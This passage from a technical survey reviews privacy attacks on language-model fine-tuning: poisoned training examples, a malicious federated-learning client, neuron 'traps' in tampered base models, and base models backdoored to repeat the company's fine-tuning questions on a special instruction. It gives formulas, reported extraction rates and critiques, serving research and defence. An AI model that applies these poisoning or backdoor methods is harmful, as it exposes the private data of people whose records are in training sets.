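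Label flipping also has a best number of copies when the attacker sees only the classifier's top answer, and Chaudhari and colleagues found that this number differs from one photograph to the next. The best number of decoys probably varies too. Al Mamun and colleagues say that the strength of the data-only attack depends on the ratio of poisons to ordinary examples, so 100 may be too many for a small dataset and too few for a large one. An attacker could plant an invented secret in their own data and tune the number on the surrogate, but would have to guess the size of the victim's dataset.

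At 100 poisons per secret, the data-only experiment on images and text needed 10,000 poisons among 200,000 training examples to attack 100 secrets. The Llama models trained on about 51,000 questions, so if the researchers used 100 poisons for each of the 100 secrets there too, about one training example in six was a poison. Attacking a single person would take far fewer poisons, but most of the published success rates come from attacking all 100 secrets together. The poisons for one secret may have helped expose the others, since the secrets' prefixes can be identical except for the name.

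### One malicious client among ten

Federated learning gives an outsider control over part of the training. In each round, participants, called clients, train their own copies of the model, and a server averages these copies and sends the result back. A malicious client can train its copy with any objective, including one that negates the loss on neighbouring values so that training raises it.

Al Mamun and colleagues simulated ten clients with 10,000 examples each. Nine trained normally, and some of their records contained the 100 secrets. The tenth client was malicious and held only poisons. The server weighted each client by the size of its dataset, so the malicious client contributed a tenth of every average, which also cut the effective weight $\alpha$ to a tenth. The attack still raised the probability of 83–100% of the secrets above 0.5, depending on the model. In the models that also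 read images, extraction rose from 1–9% to 86–100%.

Such a small share may be enough partly because the attack repeats. A malicious client receives the current model in every round and can raise the loss on the decoys again after each averaging step, whereas the attacker in the privacy game moves only once. The language models went through 80 rounds.

A client can also learn secrets from the shared model without interfering with its training. The attacker in *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) follows the rules of federated learning and uses prefixes from its own data to extract personal information that only other clients hold. Such a client sends the server no suspicious updates, but it can extract only what the model has memorised anyway. That was very little in Al Mamun and colleagues' simulation, where none of the Llama models gave any of the 100 secrets a probability above 0.1 without poisoning.

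However, the honest clients' training was unusually repetitive. Each client made ten passes over its data per round, so a client that took part in all 80 rounds would have trained on each secret 800 times. Every pass lowers the loss on the true value, which the attacker cannot do directly. The experiment shows that one malicious client in ten can be enough under these conditions, but it does not show how many rounds or passes the attack needs.

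### What the attacker has to know

Al Mamun and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a secret as the values that differ from it in at most $k$ positions. An attacker who doesn't know the secret cannot use this definition to choose values. In the GPT-2 example, the decoys were random numbers after the right prefix.

Randomly chosen decoys are rarely close to the secret. Two random nine-digit numbers agree in fewer than one position on average. Only 81 numbers differ from a given secret in exactly one digit, and the chance that 100 random decoys include any of them is less than one in 100,000. The attacker is therefore raising the loss on numbers scattered across the whole range, so the image of a pit with steep sides fits the experiment only loosely.

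The attacker evidently doesn't need close neighbours, though closer ones might work better. In Rashid and colleagues' membership inference attack, altering characters in the copies helped most at a noise level of 30%, and heavier noise weakened the attack because the copies no longer resembled the original. That attacker already had the record, whereas someone looking for an unknown number could move the decoys closer only by learning part of it first.

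The need to know the prefix is a bigger restriction. Furukawa and Oprea describe the attack as one on structured information with known record prefixes. In the medical form experiments, the attacker had the victim's whole form except the missing number, including the patient's name, date of birth and medical details. An insurer or a former employee might have such a form, but a stranger would not. Al Mamun and colleagues say the attacker must know the format of the record, but that understates the requirement, because a blank form doesn't contain the patient's name. Panda and colleagues tested queries with the wrong name and other wrong details, and a similar test here would show how much of the form the attacker needs.

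### Twenty passes over the secret

Outside federated learning, Al Mamun and colleagues trained every language model for 20 epochs, or passes over the data. Furukawa and Oprea stopped after three, because by then the loss on unseen examples had reached its minimum. A company that fine-tunes a model for practical use has the same reason to stop early. If it also stopped after three epochs, its model would train only three times on a secret that appears once in the data.

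Fewer passes would weaken both forces in the data-only attack, since the model would see both the secret and each poison less often. It is hard to predict from the 20-epoch results how much of the effect would remain. The attack might still work if the secret's loss fell below that of neighbouring values early in training and the decoys could then widen the gap, but three passes might be too few for that gap to appear.

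Rashid and colleagues trained for at most five epochs, stopped earlier if the model began to overfit, and gained much less from loss raising. They attacked Llama 2 7B, trying to reconstruct 500 records containing personal information from the first fifth of each record. Loss raising increased the number they recovered from 8 to 32 with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the number rose from 0 to 5, whereas Al Mamun and colleagues report recovering 100 out of 100 secrets with the same model and method.

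The shorter training is only one possible reason for the difference. Rashid and colleagues raised the loss before fine-tuning began, so the victim's training could gradually undo the increase, while Al Mamun and colleagues kept raising the loss throughout training. Reconstructing the remaining four-fifths of a record is also harder than completing a single number.

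## Extracting other contributors' questions from crowdsourced fine-tuning data

Al Mamun and colleagues' attacker must know the exact text that precedes the secret, but Furukawa and Oprea study an attacker who knows only the subject of the fine-tuning data. This attacker contributes a few examples to the data, doesn't know which base model the company uses, and later sees only the text that the fine-tuned model generates.

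The attacker wants whole questions that other people contributed, rather than a number in a known place. Companies fine-tune chatbots on pairs of questions and answers, and some collect these from the public, through conversations that users submit or logs of a chatbot the company hosts. A question can contain private details about the person who asked it, and a good set of specialised questions is expensive to put together. The attacker needs the answers less, because they can ask the model each recovered question.

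### A topic request in place of the prefix

In the main experiments of *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning lowered the loss on the questions as well as the answers, so the model could memorise both. According to the paper, several popular fine-tuning tools do this by default. A memorised question is still hard for a chatbot user to extract, because the model learned it as text that a user writes, and a hosted chatbot writes only the answer.

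In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, only the markers that open a user's turn. The model wrote questions, many of which closely resembled ones in its fine-tuning data. People who run an open model on their own computer can use this method, but an outsider normally can't use it on a hosted model because the service adds the markers itself.

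The attacker can also use poisoned examples to extract questions by topic. The attacker contributes an ordinary question with its answer, and a second example in which a user asks for a question on some topic, such as matrices in linear algebra, and the reply is the question from the first example. The model learns from these pairs to answer a topic request with a question like those in its training data. Once the company deploys the model, the attacker requests questions on hundreds of topics, and some of the replies are questions that other people contributed. The topic request works like a prefix, although it never preceded those people's questions in the training data.

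Zhang and colleagues measured such a shortcut in a related attack, where the provider of the base model plants it. They compared the words the model predicted after "Please" in its replies to the planted request with those it predicted after "Please" in users' questions. The planted training cut the divergence between the two distributions from 0.61 to 0.11, where zero means they are identical. The model's replies had come to draw on what it had learned about questions. Furukawa and Oprea report no such measurement, but their poisons presumably work the same way.

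If so, this attack has little in common with label flipping or suffix poisoning, which make the victim's record stand out by contradicting it. The poisons here give the attacker access to what the model would have memorised anyway. They don't contradict the victim's question, and they may not make the model memorise it any more firmly.

### Five topics out of 416

Furukawa and Oprea listed 416 topics with help from ChatGPT, without looking at the target data. The attacker can request questions on any of these topics, but the poisons cover only five.

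To choose the five, the attacker works with public questions on the same subject. The idea is that a model will more readily reproduce questions that resemble those in the poisons, so the poisons should resemble as many other questions as possible. Each topic $a$ gets the score

$$S(a) = \text{average of } \cos(\phi(x), \phi(z))$$

over all questions $x$ on that topic and all questions $z$ on other topics. The function $\phi$, an embedding model, turns a question into a vector, and questions with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Quadratic equations and factoring scored high for mathematics, while vectors and surface area scored low. In a test on one model, poisons on the five highest-scoring topics extracted more than poisons on the five lowest by all four measures, and the difference was statistically significant for three of them.

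The number of topics matters much less. When the researchers spread the poisons over one to twenty topics on a small model of their own, they recovered between 1.15% and 1.36% of the questions.

### Spending the queries where they pay

By default, the attacker collects an average of 100 replies per topic. For some topics the model mostly invents questions, and queries on those are wasted. The attacker can't see the target model's probabilities to rank the replies, so they use a surrogate model that has not trained on the company's data. Each reply's score is the surrogate's loss on it, given the topic request, so specialised questions score higher than ones any model could invent. After each round of 50 replies per topic, the attacker drops the 20% of topics with the lowest average score.

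The method resembles calibration but uses only half of the formula. The attacker knows how unlikely a reply is under a model that never saw the data, but not what probability the target model assigns to it. A garbled question would therefore also score high.

Adaptive querying beat an even spread in 15 of 16 comparisons, but never by more than 0.6 percentage points. The schedule leaves little room for a larger gain because the first round uses half the budget on all the topics and the second uses another 40% on four-fifths of them. Only the last tenth goes to a noticeably smaller selection.

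### What counts as a recovered question

The main measure is near-verbatim extraction. It compares a reply with a training question by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

Furukawa and Oprea count a question as recovered if at least one reply reaches a similarity above 0.80 for the mathematics dataset, or 0.75 for the dataset that also contains programming problems. They chose these thresholds by inspecting examples, and left out the attacker's own questions.

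A second measure, semantic extraction, counts a question as recovered if the embeddings of the question and a reply have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85. The measure comes from Barbero and colleagues, who found that counting edits misses many obvious matches. In one of their examples, the model reproduced a multiple-choice question with different wrong options, which gave an edit-based similarity of only 0.70 but an embedding similarity of 0.986. They used a threshold of 0.95 and a different embedding model, so the rates in the two papers are not comparable.

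Both measures suit someone who wants to copy a set of questions, but they show very little about whether secrets leak. Suppose a question of 250 characters contains a nine-digit social security number, and the model reproduces everything except those nine digits, all of which it gets wrong. The similarity is $1 - 9/250 \approx 0.96$, so the question counts as recovered although the secret is safe. Similarly, in one of the paper's examples, a programming problem about suggesting product names, the model reproduced most of the question but changed a sample search from "havana" to "haiti".

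These rates therefore can't be converted into exposure, because a whole question has no list of possible values to rank. They also can't be compared with the 10% of 12-digit numbers that Panda and colleagues extracted, because that figure counts only numbers with every digit correct. To measure how topic requests affect secrets, researchers would have to plant canaries in the honest questions and count how often the model writes them correctly.

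### Results with 100 poisons

The researchers fine-tuned four models for three epochs on 5,040 honest records and 100 poisons, which made up about 2% of the total. The honest records came from either OpenMathInstruct-2, which contains mathematics questions, or AceReason, which contains mathematics and programming. The 2% figure seems to count only the topic requests. The attacker's 100 questions also appeared with their ordinary answers, apparently among the 5,040 records, so the attacker would have to supply nearly 4% of the data.

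The table gives near-verbatim extraction rates. In the "direct" column, the attacker submits complete examples. In the "hosted" column, a chatbot writes the questions and answers.

| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned, no poisons | Direct | Hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.51% | 1.84% | 6.48% | 2.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.36% | 2.31% | 2.77% | 2.50% |
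| Qwen2.5-14B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.04% | 2.38% | 8.44% | 3.49% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, OpenMathInstruct | 0.46% | 1.85% | 4.47% | 2.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 0.34% | 1.19% | 1.28% | 1.86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 0.00% | 1.90% | 6.07% | 2.14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AceReason | 0.26% | 1.84% | 2.59% | 2.76% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B, AceReason | 0.26% | 1.21% | 5.53% | 1.87% |

Direct poisoning worked best on Qwen2.5-14B with OpenMathInstruct, where it raised the number of recovered questions from roughly 120 to 420. In that setting, 50 poisoned examples did about as well, with a recovery rate of 8.84%, and 200 reached 11.3%. Direct poisoning also recovered more questions than tampering with the base model in all eight comparisons.

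In the weakest case, Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason, the rise from 1.19% to 1.28% is about five questions, and with 50 poisons the rate was 0.84%, lower than with none. Llama's gain on OpenMathInstruct is also doubtful, because the paper gives the rate with 100 poisons as 2.77% in one place and 3.18% in another, a difference nearly as large as the gain. Neither the model nor the dataset alone predicts where the attack will work. On Llama it worked poorly with OpenMathInstruct and well with AceReason, while on Qwen2.5-7B the reverse was true.

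Semantic extraction rose in all eight rows, more clearly in the weak ones. For Qwen2.5-7B on AceReason, it rose from 2.33% to 4.33%. AceReason questions are long, averaging about 170 tokens, so a model may often reproduce a question's content without getting enough of the wording right.

The attack partly failed on a third dataset, Finance Alpaca, which contains short general and financial questions. Here the researchers prompted the models with common opening words instead of topics. Poisoning raised near-verbatim extraction for Llama and Mistral but lowered it for both Qwen models, from 2.04% to 1.24% for the larger one. On the main datasets, topic requests usually worked better than opening words. On AceReason, for example, Llama reproduced 6.07% of the questions when given topics and 1.64% when given opening words.

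An attacker who sends more queries recovers more questions. Ten times as many queries tripled the recovery rate for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenMathInstruct, to 19.31%. But with an average of 1,000 replies per topic, the attacker has a lot of text to sort through and no sure way to tell real questions from invented ones.

Invented questions can still be useful training data for a competitor who wants to copy the model's abilities. Furukawa and Oprea trained copies of the model on extracted questions and the target model's answers, then scored how closely each copy's answers matched the reference answers. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 24.0, a copy built without poisoning scored 30.3, one built with poisoning scored 31.0, and the company's own model scored 32.5. Poisoning added very little, even though the researchers had selected the extracted questions closest to the real ones, which an attacker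 couldn't do.

### When a chatbot writes the poisons

In the hosted setting, the attacker asks the company's chatbot for a question on a chosen topic, then asks it that question in a new conversation. The company saves both conversations and trains on them. The attacker writes only the requests for questions. In the experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash served as the chatbot, and the attacker varied the questions by specifying their first word.

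Hosted poisoning raised near-verbatim extraction in all eight cases, but only by 0.7 percentage points on average, compared with 2.9 for direct submission. For both Qwen models on AceReason, it raised extraction slightly more than direct submission did.

The lower figure probably better reflects what a stranger could achieve. In the direct experiments, the attacker's 100 questions came from the same dataset as the other contributors' questions. A real attacker who knows only the subject would have to write questions or take them from a public collection, and these might be much less similar to the other contributors' questions. The researchers suggest that this difference partly explains the gap. They did not test direct submission with questions from elsewhere, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain.

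### Training on the answers only

A company can leave the questions out of the loss. This greatly weakened the attack in the four cases that Furukawa and Oprea tested:

| Model and dataset | Loss on everything: no poisons | Loss on everything: poisons | Loss on answers: no poisons | Loss on answers: poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, OpenMathInstruct | 1.84% | 6.48% | 1.19% | 1.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMathInstruct | 2.31% | 2.77% | 0.93% | 1.07% |
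| Qwen2.5-7B, AceReason | 1.19% | 1.28% | 0.61% | 0.38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AceReason | 1.90% | 6.07% | 0.61% | 0.77% |

The poisons still work as training examples in this setting because they put the attacker's question in the answer. The model therefore learns to respond to a topic request with a question, but it has memorised much less of other people's questions. Even so, poisoning raised semantic extraction in all four cases, for instance from 1.88% to 2.89% for Llama on AceReason, perhaps partly because answers often repeat parts of the question.

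A model can apparently memorise questions even when training does not directly teach it to predict them. Barbero and colleagues examined Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning on the quality of its answers. It reproduced some of its training questions word for word, and the probability of some questions rose from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$ during that training. The researchers could not explain why this happened.

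### Could the matches be chance?

A model that writes tens of thousands of mathematics questions will sometimes write one that resembles a training question it has not memorised. To check how often this happens, Furukawa and Oprea sent the same topic requests to each model before fine-tuning. The models' outputs matched at most 0.51% of the questions in the two main datasets.

But fine-tuning also teaches a model what the dataset's questions look like, and a model that imitates them well will match more of them by chance. Such matches are fairly easy to get with OpenMathInstruct-2. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025) had a Llama model write about 592,000 of its roughly 600,000 questions in imitation of two existing collections. Many of the questions are likely to share a pattern and differ mainly in names and numbers, and questions that differ in this way can still count as matches at the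 threshold of 0.80.

Comparing poisoned with unpoisoned models removes only part of the problem. Both models were trained on the same honest questions, but the poisoned one also learned, from questions taken from the dataset, to answer topic requests in the dataset's style.

AceReason's questions are too long for a model to match often by imitating their style. However, *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collected its 383,000 questions from existing datasets, so the base models' pretraining data may have included some of them. The problem about product names, for example, is a well-known exercise from the programming site LeetCode. Fine-tuning could lead a model to reproduce questions it memorised in pretraining, without the contributor's copy having leaked.

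A model's output can exactly match a passage it was not trained on. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) identified passages that a model could complete, deleted them from its training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them word for word. Most of these had near-copies or overlapping fragments left in the data, or followed a simple pattern. When the researchers also removed partial matches, the share dropped to about 1%.

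In the experiment with loss on answers only, the rate for Llama on AceReason fell from 6.07% to 0.77%. This is some evidence that the recovered questions came from fine-tuning, because the poisons should have worked nearly as well in that setting if they only brought out questions from pretraining or taught the model a style. The matches mostly depend on training the model to predict the honest questions, although that training could teach it to imitate them as well as to memorise them.

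A test on datasets of different sizes suggests the opposite. With 100 poisons, the attack on Qwen2.5-7B recovered 6.79% of 2,500 questions, 6.48% of 5,040 and 7.51% of 10,000. Furukawa and Oprea conclude that a fixed number of poisons suffices as the dataset grows. But the number of queries was also fixed, and halving it on the dataset of 5,040 cut the rate from 6.48% to 3.99%. If the model were writing out memorised questions, the same number of replies would be spread over four times as many questions in the largest dataset as in the smallest, and the share recovered should fall. Chance matches would produce a level share, because the chance of matching one question doesn't depend on how many others the company holds. However, larger datasets also mean more training steps, which might have strengthened memorisation enough to hide the decline.

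Comparing the replies with questions from the same dataset that the model never trained on would show whether most of the matches are leaks or chance. If the replies matched 8% of the training questions, most of those matches would be leaks if the rate for unused questions were 1%, but chance if it were 7%. Furukawa and Oprea do not report this comparison, although OpenMathInstruct-2 contains nearly 595,000 questions that they did not use for fine-tuning.

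## Tampered base models that leak the fine-tuning data

Furukawa and Oprea's attacker has to get examples into a company's training data. Other attackers instead publish a tampered base model for the company to fine-tune. They cannot control the text that precedes a secret in the data, but they choose the weights that fine-tuning starts from.

### A unit that stores one example

Feng and Tramèr turn single units of a neural network into traps. Each trap copies one training example into the model's weights and keeps it there until training ends. A unit multiplies its input $x$ by a list of weights $w$, adds a bias $b$, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

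$$h = \max(0,\; w\cdot x + b)$$

While the output is zero, training leaves $w$ and $b$ alone. The attacker sets the bias so low that very few examples activate the unit. When an example $\hat x$ does activate it, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the values to

$$w' = w - \eta g\,\hat x \qquad\qquad b' = b - \eta g$$

where $g$ is the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. The weights change by a multiple of the example, and the bias changes by the same multiple of 1. The attacker knows the original values, so they can divide one change by the other to recover the example. Suppose the example is (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) and $\eta g$ is 100. The weights change by −20, −90 and −50 and the bias by −100, and division gives back 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5.

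Earlier attacks on federated learning read examples from individual updates in this way. An attacker who has published a base model sees only the final weights, after thousands of further steps, so the unit must stop learning once it has stored an example. For any later input $x$, the first update has lowered the sum inside the unit by

$$\eta g\,(\hat x\cdot x + 1)$$

If no input contains negative numbers and $g$ is positive and large enough, the sum is now below zero for every input. The unit's output stays at zero, so later training steps do not change the stored example.

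The attacker makes $g$ large by connecting the unit to the rest of the network through a very large weight. When the trap fires, its signal overwhelms the model's prediction and pushes it towards an arbitrary class. With $C$ classes, that class is wrong with probability $1-1/C$. If it is wrong, a stronger signal raises the loss, so $g$ is positive and the trap closes. If it is right, the training step opens the trap wider, and the trap then absorbs a useless mixture of examples. Feng and Tramèr therefore expect $k$ well-adjusted traps to capture $k(1-1/C)$ examples, or about 58 for 64 traps and ten classes.

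A trap can also blend two examples if both activate it in the same batch. In a test on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, about ten could activate each trap. With batches of 64, the chance that a batch containing one of them also contained another was about 6%. Most of the reconstructed photographs looked identical to the originals.

### Capturing whole sentences

That test used a small, simple network, but Feng and Tramèr also built traps into two transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They used ViT-B/32, which classifies images, and BERT-base, which they fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. A transformer processes a sentence as separate tokens, so simple traps would capture single words from many different sentences. The attacker instead makes an early layer average all the tokens, which gives every token in a sentence the same signature. A group of traps, one for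 each position in the sentence, then responds to one range of signatures, so the traps fire together, store the sentence word by word and close together.

Feng and Tramèr show reconstructions but give no overall recovery rate. One list for BERT contains 16 reconstructed sentences, of which 13 include a complete question from the training data, some with a few stray words at the end. That is about 0.2% of the 5,452 questions in the training data. Feng and Tramèr also recovered recognisable grey pictures from the image model.

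Feng and Tramèr tested the attack under favourable conditions. They set the traps' thresholds using the victim's own data, though loosely, to imitate an attacker with similar public data. They mostly used fewer traps than classes, because a trap that fails to close can wreck the whole model, and they report only runs in which this did not happen. A victim whose fine-tuning collapsed would presumably try again with other settings. They also assumed plain gradient descent. Adam, which is more common for language models, rescales the update to each weight separately, and this would probably distort the ratios that the attacker needs.

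The traps also use up some of the model's capacity. In the image model, they occupied 4 of the 12 blocks of layers and 320 of the 768 features. Test accuracy on a standard set of object photographs fell from 95.0% to 82.6%, a drop that a victim would notice if they compared the model with the untampered original. Feng and Tramèr suggest hiding the drop by starting from a larger model.

An attacker normally needs the fine-tuned weights to read the traps, but Feng and Tramèr also read them in the small network using only queries. They varied one input value at a time until the trap switched on, which reveals the stored weights up to a constant factor, and recovered an image in under 10,000 queries. The attacker must be able to input arbitrary numbers and receive precise scores, and Zhang and colleagues object that a hosted chatbot allows neither.

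Membership inference is much easier with queries. The attacker builds a unit that only one chosen example can activate, so the unit's weights change only if that example is in the training data. The attacker can then tell with certainty whether the example was included by comparing the model's output on it before and after fine-tuning. Feng and Tramèr use the same idea to attack privately trained models.

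### Abnormal losses on chosen examples

Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper that is also called *Privacy Backdoors*, use ordinary training to tamper with the model. Their attacker already has a set of target records and wants to know which of them a company will train on. Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it to minimise

$$\alpha\,\bar{\mathcal L}(D_{\text{aux}}) \;\mp\; (1-\alpha)\,\bar{\mathcal L}(D_{\text{target}})$$

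where $\bar{\mathcal L}$ is the average loss, $D_{\text{aux}}$ is ordinary data that keeps the model useful, and $D_{\text{target}}$ holds the targets. For image models the sign is minus, so the loss on the targets goes up. Fine-tuning then lowers it sharply for the targets in the company's data and much less for the others.

Raising the loss worked less well on language models, so Wen and colleagues lowered it instead, making the model memorise the targets before fine-tuning. During fine-tuning, the model tends to forget the targets unless the company's data contains them too. This avoids the problem with inserting copies of a suspected secret into the training data. Those copies stay there until training ends, so the model becomes confident whether or not the real secret is present.

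The table gives the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. The image model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with text. The first two text rows are for GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters, and the last is for a medical version of BERT.

| Fine-tuning data | Normal base model | Tampered base model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 5.9% | 16.4% |
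| ImageNet photographs | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Varied texts with personal details | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented diagnoses in medical notes | 56.0% | 91.0% |

The last row's baseline is uncertain because an earlier version of the paper gives 2.4% instead of 56.0%, though the tampered figure barely differs between the versions. In the GPT-Neo experiments, each personal record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes it easier to detect than a secret that someone typed once.

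The tampering was hard to detect from the models' general performance. Accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning was 74.8% instead of 75.0%, and GPT-Neo's loss on unseen Wikipedia text was the same to two decimal places. The attack worked on models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. It remained strong after 20,000 steps of fine-tuning, whereas the random poisons in neural phishing lost much of their effect after even a short wait.

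Records the attacker had not targeted also became more exposed. For the varied texts, the true-positive rate on untargeted records was 66.4%, against 4.9% with a normal base model. The model had never seen these records before fine-tuning, so earlier memorisation cannot explain the rise. Perhaps training on personal records teaches a model to memorise more records of that kind, as Panda and colleagues propose for neural phishing. Wen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but it matters for secrets the attacker doesn't know. Membership inference alone reveals such a secret only if the attacker tests every possible value.

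### Unlearning as an attack

Developers use unlearning to make a model forget particular records, usually by raising its loss on them. Rashid and colleagues, as described above, turn it on altered copies of the records they want to expose. Starting from the weights $\theta_0$, each step moves uphill on the altered copies $D'$:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_0; D') \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal L(\theta'; D^*) \le \epsilon$$

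The constraint limits the loss on $D^*$, a set of 500 passages of ordinary text.

For membership inference, the attacker adds, removes or swaps characters or words in each record. After fine-tuning, the attacker subtracts each record's loss under the original model from its loss under the victim's model. This calibration takes little compute because the attacker already has the original model and needs no shadow models. On Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the true-positive rate for personal records at 1% false positives rose from 19.2% to 61.6%. For news summaries, this score hardly worked, reaching 2.4% at best. The loss under the victim's model alone did better there, and tampering raised its true-positive rate from 8.2% to 24.0%.

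Rashid and colleagues describe the loss in model performance as negligible. That is fair for the news data, where perplexity on unseen text rose from 16.0 to at most 16.3. In the experiment with personal records, it rose from 9.15 to about 11.0, an increase a careful developer could notice.

To extract text that they don't have, the attacker needs the start of each record. They add wrong endings of 15 to 20 tokens and raise the loss on the result. It matters how they choose the endings:

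| Model and data, 500 records each | Normal base model | Random words as endings | The model's own guesses as endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, news | 93 | 124 | 177 |
| Llama 2, personal records | 8 | 15 | 32 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), news | 79 | 91 | 120 |
| GPT-Neo (1.3 billion), personal records | 42 | 68 | 103 |

Suppressing the model's own guesses helps more than suppressing random words, probably because the guesses are the endings most likely to appear in place of the true one, while random words were already unlikely. The same reasoning suggests that an attacker who wants a card number should suppress plausible numbers in the right format, as Al Mamun and colleagues do.

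Repeating the personal records greatly increased the number recovered from the tampered Llama 2, from 32 when each appeared once to 245 when each appeared five times and 402 at ten. Models memorise repeated text without any tampering, so the attack does not account for all of that rise. Giving the attacker the first half of each record instead of the first fifth helped less, with 72 records recovered.

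### A base model that repeats the company's questions

Zhang and colleagues describe a malicious provider who, before releasing a model, trains it on public questions to obey a special instruction. The instruction gives an opening word, and the model must reply with a question from its training data that begins with that word, or reply that there is none. When a company later fine-tunes the model on its own questions and answers, the same instruction makes the model output the company's questions. The provider does not need to have the company's records or to know how they begin.

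In one version, the provider adds reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$\text{reward} = \frac{2\,|p|}{|x| + |r|}$$

where $r$ is the model's reply, $x$ is the training question that matches it for longest from the start, and $|p|$ is the length of that match. An exact copy earns 1. A reply that goes wrong at the first word earns nothing, however similar the rest is.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of 5,000 examples, a general one and one that mixes general and financial questions. The attacker took common opening words from public datasets, which was enough because people start questions in similar ways. The 50 most common opening words covered 88.5% of the general set and 96.4% of the mixed one. In the best case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of a company's questions word for word. The figure reached 94.9% when the attacker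 had a full list of opening words and the number of questions that began with each.

Both rates required very many queries. For the first, the attacker drew 2,000 replies for each opening word they kept, from a list of at least 50. The second took 200 replies per question, or about a million in all. With 15,000 replies, a tampered 7-billion-parameter Qwen model leaked 39.6% of the questions in the general set, compared with 5.0% for a normal one.

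Topic-based poisoning beat a tampered base model in Furukawa and Oprea's tests. But they used far fewer queries than Zhang and colleagues did for their best results, and made three passes over the data instead of five.

An exact copy of a question includes any card number in it, so these rates are better evidence about leaked secrets than the near-verbatim rates for crowdsourced data. But random digits are harder to memorise than ordinary sentences, and Zhang and colleagues did not plant any random digits in the training data. The attack also depends on the company training its model to predict the questions. When the company trained only on the answers, the average match between reply and question, measured in the same way as the reward, fell from 29.8% to 5.2%.

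A provider who publishes a model may not know who has used it. Zhang and colleagues make its use detectable by also training the model to give a fixed nonsense answer to a nonsense prompt. After fine-tuning, the Qwen model still gave that answer in 99 of 100 attempts and the Llama model in 81, while models without this training never did.

### When the victim uses LoRA

The attacker doesn't control how the company fine-tunes the model, and many companies use LoRA. Feng and Tramèr did not test their traps with LoRA. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so their traps could not store anything in those weights.

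The other attacks still work to varying degrees. The table gives true-positive rates on personal records at 1% false positives, before and after tampering.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, GPT-Neo | 4.9% → 87.4% | 2.0% → 32.6% |
| Rashid and colleagues, Llama 2 | 19.2% → 61.6% | 7.4% → 10.6% |

With a variant of LoRA that also stores the base model at four-bit precision, Wen and colleagues' attack reached only 4.9%, and Rashid and colleagues extracted no personal records.

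LoRA hardly affected the malicious provider's attack. The average match between reply and question went from 29.8% to 30.6% for Qwen and from 43.3% to 40.0% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why their attack withstands LoRA so much better. Al Mamun and colleagues also extracted nearly every secret from models trained with LoRA, so a company can't rely on LoRA for protection.

### What control of the weights buys

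An attacker who tampers with the base model always acts before it trains on the secret, while Panda and colleagues' poisons may come too late if the company shuffles its data. Tampering also leaves nothing suspicious in the company's data. Wen and colleagues argue that developers who curate their data would probably find and remove mislabelled examples, whereas hardly anyone inspects weights, and nobody can tell what weights are for by reading them.

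The attacker can also put far more effort into the model than a contributor could. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-Neo for 3,000 steps to prepare it for 500 records. An attacker can even set the weights of a trap by hand, without having to find data that would produce them. But the attacker can't renew the effect once the model is public, whereas a malicious client in federated learning can try again in every round.

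The main drawback for the attacker is that the victim must choose the tampered model. Wen and colleagues counted more than a million open models on Hugging Face, where any registered user can upload another. A newcomer's model must perform well despite the tampering to give people a reason to pick it. Furukawa and Oprea point out that a company can also avoid the attack by using a trusted source. But one popular tampered model could expose the data of every company that fine-tunes it. Publishing a model therefore suits an attacker who would accept anyone's data, while inserting examples is better for targeting a particular company.

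An attacker can also compromise a model through merging, as in *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs*. The victim might merge the attacker's model with their own to gain a skill that theirs lacks, which can expose their fine-tuning data even if they chose a trustworthy base model.

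## How these attacks compare with other data poisoning

Most research on data poisoning concerns attackers who want a model to make mistakes. They use many of the same tools as the attackers described so far, including mislabelled copies, matched gradients and tampered base models, but they have no interest in what other people's training data contains.

### The usual aims

Tramèr and colleagues sort earlier poisoning attacks into three kinds. Indiscriminate attacks lower a model's accuracy on all inputs until it is unusable. Targeted attacks make the model misclassify one chosen input. Backdoor attacks make it misbehave only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

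Chen and colleagues write each aim as a quantity for the attacker to minimise. In the table, $f$ is the poisoned model, $y$ is the correct label of an input $x$, $t$ is the label the attacker wants, and $x\oplus\delta$ is $x$ with the trigger added.

| Aim | Quantity to minimise | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy overall | $-\mathcal L(f(x),y)$ | all test inputs |
| Misclassify one input | $\mathcal L(f(x),t)$ | the chosen input |
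| Plant a trigger | $\mathcal L(f(x\oplus\delta),t)$ | any input with the trigger |

All three formulas describe a single trained model, but an attacker who wants private information needs a difference between two models, one trained with the victim's record and one without it.

### One flipped label, two uses

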